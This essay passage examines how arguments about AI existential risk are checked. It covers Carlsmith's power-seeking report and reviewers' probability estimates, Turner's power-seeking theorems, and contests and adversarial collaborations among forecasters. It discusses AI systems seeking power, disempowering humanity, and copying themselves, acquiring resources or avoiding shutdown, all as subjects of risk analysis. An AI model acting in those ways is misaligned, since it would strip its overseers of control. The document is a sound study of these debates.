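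A ten-point increase in a premise's probability has the most effect on the overall probability when the premise starts low. Moving the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 50% raises the overall probability by a quarter, while moving the premise about incentives from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth. The final premise is already at 95%, so increasing it can hardly raise the overall probability, though a reader who disagrees with it could lower the overall probability a great deal. Asking people for their own numbers is the quickest way to find out which premises they disagree about.

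### The reviews

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects 12 reviews that Open Philanthropy requested from a range of people, together with Carlsmith's replies to some of them. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later organised reviews by 21 superforecasters. The table shows some of the answers as percentages.

| | Can build | Incentives | Hard to make safe | $1 trillion damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
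|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
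| Superforecasters (medians) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, gave the highest estimate of the 12, more than 77%. The middle two were 2% and 3.5%. Carlsmith's employer chose the reviewers, so we can't infer from these figures what philosophers or AI researchers in general think. The figures are more useful for finding where people disagree.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave an overall estimate of 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace, a philosopher, doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070 but thought that dangerous ones would very probably cause enormous damage. The engineer was confident that people would be able to build them but expected warning signs to prevent the damage. If AI systems advance quickly, Wallace should become much more worried, but the engineer has little reason to. Readers couldn't have predicted this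 difference from the overall estimates alone.

Thorstad, another philosopher, gave an estimate about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Their differences on two premises, about how hard it is to make safe systems and about humanity losing power, account for a factor of 32,000. Anyone trying to settle the disagreement could start with those premises and set timelines aside, since Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that people will be able to build APS systems.

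The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most about whether a trillion-dollar AI disaster, once it happened, would grow until humanity lost power. The superforecasters gave this a 5% chance, and Carlsmith gave it 40%. They were much closer on whether such a disaster would happen at all. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith notes that the superforecasters' medians for the first four premises imply a 10% chance, while his own numbers imply about 14%. Arguing about how societies recover from AI disasters would therefore address more of their disagreement than arguing about whether power-seeking systems will do serious damage.

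Carlsmith and the forecasters also disagreed about whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. He put the probability at 95%, and they put it at 40%. Carlsmith regards this as mostly a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. That seems right, since a good record of forecasting elections and oil prices is no evidence of good judgement about which futures are valuable.

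Carlsmith's estimate had risen to more than 10% by May 2022. His note in the report gives only the new total, so readers can't see which premises he changed his mind about. After the superforecasters' reviews, he moved somewhat toward their view, because he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him. He didn't move far, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

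### Words that change meaning

Some of the reviewers' disagreement was about what words meant. Garfinkel and Carlsmith discussed what counts as planning, using the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The full program simulates how a game might continue before it chooses a move, and Garfinkel was happy to call that planning. But AlphaGo's neural network can also run without the simulations, in which case it picks a move at once and can't improve it by taking longer. Garfinkel would not call that planning in the strict sense. Carlsmith used the word more loosely, in a way that could include a network that does something like simulation internally.

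Either definition is fine if the author uses it throughout. Under the loose definition, more systems count as planners, so it is more likely that people will build some, but less clear that all of them would pursue power in the way the later premises require. If the author uses the loose definition early on and the strict one later, every premise can be plausible without the premises supporting the conclusion. To test for this, a reviewer can replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs and check whether each premise still looks true.

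One superforecaster gave two forecasts because he saw two possible definitions of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged them into a single number for the public spreadsheet, but that number isn't a forecast under either definition.

Arguments against worrying about AI can have the same fault. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the view that we should work on human frailty and needn't spend much on doomsday scenarios. If "frailty" includes any human failing that could contribute to an AI disaster, then of course preventing disasters involves reducing frailty, and the claim is uninformative. If the word means something narrower, some disasters may not depend on frailty.

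### Does multiplying premises push the answer down?

Several reviewers thought Carlsmith's method was biased towards low numbers. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy". One cause is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get above 53% when she multiplies the probabilities of six premises, or above 12% with twenty, however convinced she is of the conclusion.

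Another cause is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be careless or careful with AI. In a careless world, each of six steps towards disaster has an 80% chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 20% chance. Taken alone, every step looks 50% likely, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the chance of all six, by her own lights, is

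$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^6 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)^6 \approx 0.13$$

That is about eight times as high. If the first few steps have happened, the world is probably a careless one, so she should put the later steps at nearly 80%.

The reviews contain some evidence that this bias is real. Garfinkel was surprised that his numbers multiplied to 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of per cent, and he thought the argument's structure might have lowered his estimate. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly because he was worried about the fallacy. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. These gaps aren't conclusive, because the product of a group's medians can differ from its overall median even when each person is consistent, and an overall estimate may include routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

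Carlsmith replies that forecasting the conclusion directly has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to happen. If a catastrophe requires six conditions, its probability is the product of the six conditional probabilities, whether or not anyone writes them down. One reader of the reviews added that omitting a premise is the same as giving it a probability of 100%, so someone willing to omit a premise should be equally willing to put it at 99%.

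Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. He would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, catastrophe requires all six conditions to hold in Carlsmith's model, while in Soares's any one of several could be enough. But Soares's approach can be biased in the opposite direction, toward overestimating the risk. If survival requires six things and a cautious forecaster gives each a 90% chance, she gets a 47% chance of catastrophe, even if she thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

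Carlsmith tried restating his argument with fewer premises, and with premises about things going well, and got about 5% risk each time. This is a weak test, as he partly admits, because he was used to the original six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test is to write down a direct estimate of the risk before multiplying the premises' probabilities, then look for the reason if the estimate and the product differ. Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether their two estimates differed significantly, and in which direction. Reviewers in the earlier round weren't asked this.

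### Turner's power-seeking theorems

Carlsmith's argument relies on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. The best-known mathematical support for this idea came from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. A small example shows how their theorems work. Suppose an AI system can either shut down or stay on and choose among three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, and shutting down gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, a system that maximizes its reward will stay on. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the system would stay on in 99% of cases.

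Turner and his colleagues prove that, in a broad class of environments, the best strategy for most ways of assigning rewards tends to keep options open, which they interpret as seeking power. The mathematics is sound, so a reviewer should look at the premises that connect it to real systems, such as the premise that training produces systems that maximise their reward.

Turner himself later doubted that premise. In a 2022 paper, he and Prasad Tadepalli wrote that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and that the real world, unlike the environments in the earlier theorems, isn't fully observable. In an essay the same year, he argued that reward changes how a system behaves during training but doesn't necessarily become the system's goal. The 2022 paper still tried to support the conclusion, using the weaker premise that changing some parameter can redirect a system's choices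 from one outcome to another. But anyone who cites the 2021 theorems as evidence about trained systems is relying on a step that Turner, their main author, has questioned.

Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to theorems of this kind, including Turner's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that Thorstad and another critic, Gallow, make mainly negative arguments. They find a lack of support for the claim that AI systems will seek power, but don't offer a comprehensive case that it is false. If they are right, someone whose worry rests on the theorems should return to what she believed before reading them. She would need a further reason to go as low as the 0.1% that Thorstad gave for the difficulty of making safe systems.

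### Scoring objections

It would help to have a standard way of recording what an objection achieves. Cooper and colleagues built one for their dataset, which contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on subjects from ethics to voting. A rater scores each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false? |
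| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the criticism? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one problem? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the share of a reader's belief in the conclusion that the critique should remove. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, that either would imply Z, and that Z is therefore 75% likely. Refuting X completely would lower Z to 50%, a reduction of a third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about one third. If the attack is only half convincing, its strength is 0.5, so it should reduce belief in Z by one sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

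Carlsmith's argument depends on all six of its premises, so an objection to any of them has a centrality of 1. An objection that halves a reader's confidence in one premise cuts the overall probability from 5.1% to 2.6%.

Separate scales also show why one critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia got an overall score near 0 and the other got one near 1. The raters found both clear and perfectly central, but they gave strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1 to the critique based on finding an "ought" in the report of her belief, and a strength of 1 to the critique based on finding one in the claim that all her beliefs are true.

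Raters can also agree on the product when their separate scores differ, as they did for the critique of approval voting. The rater who gave it the highest strength, 0.94, thought it attacked a less important part of the argument, so his product was 0.32. The others' products ran from 0.21 to 0.34, and all four overall scores were between 0.27 and 0.35. Cooper and colleagues compare only the product because, they say, people often can't tell whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one.

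The instructions to raters contain several rules that any reviewer could use. The objection that "the position does not justify its claims" normally gets zero for strength unless the critic says which claim and why. An objection that anyone holding the position would already have considered also normally gets zero, such as merely saying that a policy might have downsides. If the position is ambiguous, the rater judges the critique mainly against the plausible reading on which it does worst. A critic who attacked Carlsmith's argument using only the strict sense of planning would score badly under this rule, because Carlsmith could reply that he meant the loose sense.

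Appeals to authority get no credit for strength either. That makes sense when rating a critique, but it means a critique's score isn't a complete guide to what to believe. For example, citing the superforecasters' 1% estimate would add nothing to a critique's strength under these rules, but Carlsmith was right to treat it as some evidence about the risk.

### How far the raters agreed

Scores like these are of little use if they depend mainly on who gives them. Cooper and colleagues tested whether they do, using 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23. The raters first worked without seeing each other's scores, then discussed them for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. They were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed.

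The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings, with 0 meaning perfect agreement. The overall score counted for half of this measure, and the other scales together counted for the other half.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques that all six people rated | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| All 52 critiques | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

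The ranges run from the closest rater to the furthest. Even before discussion, every rater was closer to the final average than the best AI system tested was. The margins of error are wide for the smaller set, up to 0.073 either way before discussion.

Discussion may account for less of the improvement than the table suggests. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, rechecked most of her scores before she saw anyone else's. This alone moved her figure from 0.123 to 0.077, most of the way to the raters' final figure. She could also consult ratings by AI systems while rechecking, though she felt they helped little. A reviewer working alone can therefore probably gain a good deal by rechecking her own scores.

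When the raters disagreed, it was often because they had read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a critic. After discussion, three large disagreements remained. In one, each side still found the other's interpretation implausible.

Another critique addressed the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom because only interference by other people can. The critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and found it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Three raters gave this critique 0.70 or more overall, while Cooper gave it 0.35. The example appeals to intuition, so people whose intuitions differ may be unable to take the argument any further.

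The last case was about forced ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live, and the raters' overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far someone proposing such a policy would already have taken that right into account.

The most encouraging result is that raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion could still largely agree on how strong the critique was. That supports judging arguments separately from conclusions. But the raters were a small, like-minded group, and the final average their ratings approached was the group's own. If all six had made the same mistake, the measure would have counted it as agreement. Only a small minority of the critiques in the full dataset were about AI safety or decision theory, where the group's shared views might matter most. Cooper and colleagues accept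 that other raters might have produced different results. A harder test would have Thorstad and Soares score the same objections to Carlsmith's premises without seeing each other's ratings.

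## Organising criticism: reviewers, prizes and structured disagreement

People who disagree as sharply as Thorstad and Soares rarely work through the same argument together unless someone arranges it. An author can get some criticism with little time or money by sending a draft to colleagues. Journals, prize contests and joint projects with opponents take more time or money, but they make the author more likely to hear from critics who aren't friendly.

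### Drafts and journals

Comments on a draft can stop an error before anyone relies on it, but only if somebody looks for that kind of error. More than 100 people gave feedback on *AI 2027* before it came out, according to its website, yet the timelines model still had the faults that titotal found by running the code. An author who needs her code or one doubtful premise checked would probably do better to ask one person to check it than to ask twenty for general comments.

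Readers usually can't see what commenters said about a paper. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues thank 26 people for comments, including Eli Lifland and Holden Karnofsky, but don't show which objections they raised or which ones were accepted. Open Philanthropy's published reviews of Carlsmith's report are more useful because readers can see the objections.

At a journal, an editor chooses the referees, who usually stay anonymous and so can be blunt without damaging friendships. Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* went through this process. The hypothesis is that AI systems able to improve AI will set off accelerating growth in machine intelligence, until machines far surpass people. Thorstad argues that such a striking claim needs strong evidence. He expects growth to slow as researchers use up the easy ideas, as the scarcest input holds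 back the rest, and as hardware approaches physical limits. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. He examines defences of the hypothesis by the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, and finds neither strong enough.

Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of an AI system's research ability takes $k$ times as much research as the one before. A system that is twice as able does research twice as fast, so each doubling takes $k/2$ times as long as the last. If $k$ is 1.5, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and growth accelerates. If $k$ is 3, each takes 50% longer, and growth slows. Thorstad therefore needs to show that ideas quickly get harder to find, or that the burden of proof falls on the other side, which is partly what he argues.

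The paper appeared as a working paper in 2022 and in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. The defences it mainly answers date from 2010 and 2014, and by 2024 other researchers had built numerical models of AI systems automating AI research. Journal review seems better suited to arguments that will still matter in several years than to a forecast for 2027. Because the referees' reports are private, outsiders can't tell how much the review improved the paper.

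The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, tries to fix that last problem. It published evaluations of the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and a version of the report later appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The Unjournal then had the AI system Claude compare the versions. Claude judged that some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but that several of their larger suggestions, such as more statistical inference, had not been adopted. The Unjournal acknowledges that either the evaluators or Claude may have been wrong. This is weak evidence, but most journals publish nothing that would allow such a comparison.

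### Three contests

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the best ways of doing good, and its donors pay for much of the research on AI risk. In 2022 and 2023, people in the movement announced three large contests for criticism of their views.

| Contest | On offer | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism and red teaming, 2022 | $100,000 or more in total | A panel drawn mostly from effective altruist organisations | 341 entries; $120,000 to 31 of them |
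| Future Fund worldview prize, 2022 | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize | The funder, with superforecasters as a check | The funder collapsed before the deadline |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | $225,000 in total | An anonymous panel of staff | 135 entries; $225,000 to six of them |

In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) invited criticism of anything in effective altruism and told entrants that judges would ask, "to what extent did this cause me to change my mind about something important?" An entrant could win without finding a mistake, for example by checking the sources of an influential text and finding that they held up.

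Jennifer Lin's review of the biological anchors model won one of the top prizes, $20,000. The clearest practical result came from an entry that won only $1,000. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant rebuilt the charity evaluator GiveWell's calculation of how much good it does to treat children for parasitic worms. GiveWell agreed that it should have allowed more for the benefits fading over time, and estimated that doing so earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. The critics could show their point in a spreadsheet, and GiveWell could respond by changing a number. Critics of a movement's basic assumptions can rarely demonstrate their point so directly or offer such a specific fix. One judge suspected that more fundamental entries were less likely to recommend anything definite.

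The judges cast nearly 800 votes, a little over two per entry, so a good critique could easily have failed because two people missed its point. Their main criterion also favoured criticism that works quickly. A judge who read 170 of the entries thought really fundamental challenges don't move people on first reading and may take years to have an effect.

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) offered prizes for analysis that changed the probabilities guiding grants at the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. If AGI arrived by 2070, they gave a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because it lost control of AI. Analysis that moved the 15% to 7% or 35% would earn $500,000, and analysis that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn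 $1.5 million.

Someone who thought the fund was too worried needed much weaker evidence to win the top prize than someone who thought it wasn't worried enough. Lowering the probability from 15% to 3% divides the odds by 5.7, while raising it from 15% to 75% multiplies them by 17. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a fund that spends heavily on AI risk would particularly want to know if the risk was small.

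FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and Beckstead, who had resigned, wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. The contest still produced some criticism, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists essays by Katja Grace on counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk and by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman on why AI won't take over the world. But nobody learned whether a funder would pay $1.5 million to someone who showed that its priorities were mistaken.

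### When funders judge their critics

Beckstead and colleagues conceded that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that it was a mistake. They replied that they wanted to improve their own decisions, so it was their own probabilities that had to change. That explains why a funder should read the entries and give its opinion of them, but it doesn't show that the funder will judge them fairly. As a safeguard, superforecasters would have independently reviewed some of the popular entries. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused one of its largest prizes, the entrant would have received $200,000 or more, but the superforecasters couldn't have made the fund act on the criticism.

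The criticism contest had the same problem, and its money also came from FTX. Vaintrob and colleagues promised that judges would step aside where they had a conflict of interest, which works when an entry criticises one judge's employer but not when it criticises something all the judges share. One submission argued that effective altruists had a conflict of interest because they depended on FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It won nothing, although a judge later listed it among the entries worth reading. Weeks afterwards FTX collapsed, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The case doesn't prove that the panel was biased, since the essay hadn't predicted the collapse or the fraud and 310 entries won nothing, but it does show why a critic of a contest's funders might not trust the result.

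In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, thezvi welcomed paying for public criticism, but urged readers to examine what the announcement implied about which criticism judges would and wouldn't reward. The panel gave the essay $1,000, even though many panelists disagreed with it and all of them had a conflict of interest. Michael Nielsen, another prizewinner, suggested adding a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. Its members would also be biased, but in different ways, and an entry that both panels admired would be worth reading closely.

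In its contest rules, Open Philanthropy (2023) kept the judges' names secret so that nobody could write for a particular judge. It gave two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. It also published the judges' initial probabilities, which ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

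*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) didn't report the judges' views after the contest. When a reader asked, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as having moved those views very much. He added that the winners were naturally more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the contest was looking for challenges to the judges' views. The judges had a record of their starting probabilities, so a second set after the contest would have shown which essays changed whose mind. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the $225,000 led to better beliefs or only to some good essays.

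A prize can also be hard to interpret. One first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from low interest rates that markets didn't expect AI to make everyone rich soon, or to kill everyone. If investors expected either, they would see less reason to save, and rates would rise. thezvi had already published a rebuttal and regretted not entering it. Another reader thought it was obvious without any analysis that markets didn't expect AGI. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and economics, questioned the mechanism, because investors excited about AI might save more in order to invest, which would push rates down. Schukraft had warned that the judges found some arguments in the winning essays much more compelling than others, and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected, but he didn't say which arguments they found compelling.

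One of the third-prize essays, by Alex Bates, combined many people's probabilities for each stage of a route to catastrophe. In the comments, Jaime Sevilla objected that this treated the stages as independent. People who give one stage a high probability tend to give the others high ones too, so he would have combined the stages for each person before averaging across people. Contests could get more from such readers by paying for the best rebuttals of the winners and publishing them alongside the essays.

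### A long debate between experts and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and called the tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The tournament offered prizes for persuasion, but months of debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants.

Some participants blamed the format. They argued mainly in written comments, with teammates they often knew only by username. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another had wanted calls to explore people's assumptions. According to a reader's summary, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the best defenders of some arguments for high risk may have left.

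If these were the main reasons, a smaller group with more time and live conversation should have come closer together.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, under rules that both sides accept. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism.

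Sceptics and concerned participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
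| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by five percentage points, but many of the participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

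Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which the Forecasting Research Institute regards as moderate evidence that the disagreement doesn't come from laziness or misunderstanding. Participants spent about 1,200 hours on the project in total, if the medians are typical, and staff time was additional. The project ruled out the explanation that the participants disagreed only because they hadn't listened to each other. But the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the result may not apply to people with milder or less settled views.

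### Why no near-term crux closed the gap

The participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned participants would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, for a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

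This seems a poor return on so much effort, but there is a mathematical reason to expect it. Suppose Clara puts the risk at 20% and Sam puts it at 1%, and both think some crux is 50% likely. If it happens, Clara will go up to 24% and Sam to 2%. If it doesn't, she will go down to 16% and he will go down to zero. The gap will then be either 22 points or 16, which averages 19, exactly what it is now. In general, if both give the crux the same probability $c$, then

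$$c\,(a_1 - b_1) + (1-c)(a_0 - b_0) = a - b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are their current estimates, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark what those estimates become if the crux happens or doesn't. So a question on whose probability they agree can't be expected to bring them closer, however important both of them think it is.

Now suppose Sam thinks the crux is only 10% likely, and would raise his forecast to 6% if it happened and lower it to about 0.4% if it didn't. The gap between the two forecasts shrinks to 18 points if the crux happens and to 15.6 if it doesn't, because either way one of them is more surprised than the other. To narrow a disagreement about 2100, two people have to find a nearer event whose likelihood they already disagree about.

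As in the earlier tournament, the two groups apparently disagreed little about what would happen by 2030. Progress on many AI abilities and the economic effects of AI were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about research on making AI systems safe, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. A discovery that changed one group's views might therefore not change the other's.

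One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. Participants may have trusted their peers to notice good evidence, but if everyone waits for the others to change their minds first, even good evidence may be slow to change anyone's view.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of AI-caused harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

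Both groups also thought that AI would very probably outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after AI systems become very capable. The concerned participants expected such systems to gain power within decades. The sceptics expected that many tasks would still require people, that the physical world would slow things down and that society would respond to the dangers. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. Their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%, so they must expect most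 of the danger to come later or to take less extreme forms. Because the survey changed both the period and the list of harms, we can't tell how much each contributed to the agreement.

The two groups' forecasts had different starting points. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. Neither side can refute the other's starting point by pointing to a mistake, and there will be little evidence about which one suits AI until AI systems are much more powerful.

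The dispute may matter less for policy than you would expect from the gap between 20% and 0.12%. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One said the response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. A government that only needs to know whether the risk deserves serious attention could get an answer from this group without resolving the disagreement over its probability.

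### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will spread over decades as electricity's did. Readers soon treated them and the *AI 2027* team as opposing camps. Members of the two teams held three public debates, and the AI Futures Project published a reply to six of the essay's theses.

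In parts of the exchange, the two sides were measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor had surveyed about 50 uses of AI to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attributed this largely to caution about safety. The AI Futures Project replied that adoption depends on the boldest users, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Both findings could be right, because a hospital can take years to approve an official system while its doctors consult a chatbot on their phones. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether they mean official adoption or informal use by individuals.

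It also brought out an assumption that future AI systems will need as much experience to learn as today's do. Narayanan and Kapoor cited self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the limit comes from how much experience today's AI systems need. If future systems learn from far less data, self-driving cars will be a poor guide to them. Both sides can track this, because researchers can measure how much data systems need.

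The exchange made less progress on the main disagreement. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to start improving themselves in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, and refers readers to its existing forecasts for the reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a loop only briefly, because they think the effects of AI depend mainly on how people deploy it. Each side therefore mostly discussed the other's premises and relied largely on earlier work for its own most important premise.

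In November 2025, members of both teams published a list of points they agreed on in the magazine *Asterisk*. These included that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. This shifts the dispute from what kind of technology AI is to whether and when strong AGI will arrive, which the statement didn't settle.

### Bets

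A bet forces two people to agree on exactly what would prove one of them wrong. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his exams. He bet Matthew Barnett, at even odds, that no AI system would get As on at least five out of six of his exams by early 2029. In March 2023 GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan had a clear measure and a marking scheme he used every year, so he found out about his mistake quickly and in public.

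Bets on vaguer achievements need judges. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI systems wouldn't be able to do eight out of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and jurors could honestly disagree about that. The loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it's Marcus and $20,000 if it's Brundage. Someone who cared only about the money should take Brundage's side only if they thought AI was at least 91% likely to succeed. But both men also get publicity for their views, and the money goes to a good cause, so the odds are only a rough guide to what either believes.

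Bets on extinction are harder to arrange because nobody could collect. Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this in 2017 by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. For Yudkowsky this amounts to a loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card should accept those terms even if he sees no risk. So the bet makes the disagreement public but reveals very little about how likely Yudkowsky thought the end of the world was. A win for Caplan would also be only weak evidence about the risk after 2030.

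## Using AI systems to check forecasts and arguments

Checking takes a lot of expert time. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique, even when the texts were short. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert forecaster took 13 minutes on average to settle a forecasting question with AI help. At that rate, the paper's full set of 1,499 questions would take one person about eight weeks. AI systems can also write arguments faster than anyone can read them, so people may soon face far more claims than they can check by hand. Researchers are therefore testing whether AI systems can do some of the checking.

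### Empirical and conceptual work

Joseph Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains why some work by AI systems is harder to evaluate than other work. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of it is empirical, so researchers can test ideas by experiment. Some of it is conceptual, such as deciding whether a safety argument about today's systems would still hold for much more capable ones. People can judge this conceptual work only by reading it and arguing about it. Carlsmith expects AI systems' empirical work to be easier to evaluate, and hopes that automating it first would help people automate the conceptual work safely.

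If an AI system reports a bug in a timelines model, a person can check by rerunning the code, but checking a report that a premise about power-seeking is ambiguous requires thinking about the premise.

Developers train AI systems largely on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, so the systems tend to be worse at tasks without such feedback. METR's risk report of early 2026 found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts. It also cited anecdotes of agents doing exceptionally well on problems where progress was easy to verify.

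### Early tests on arguments

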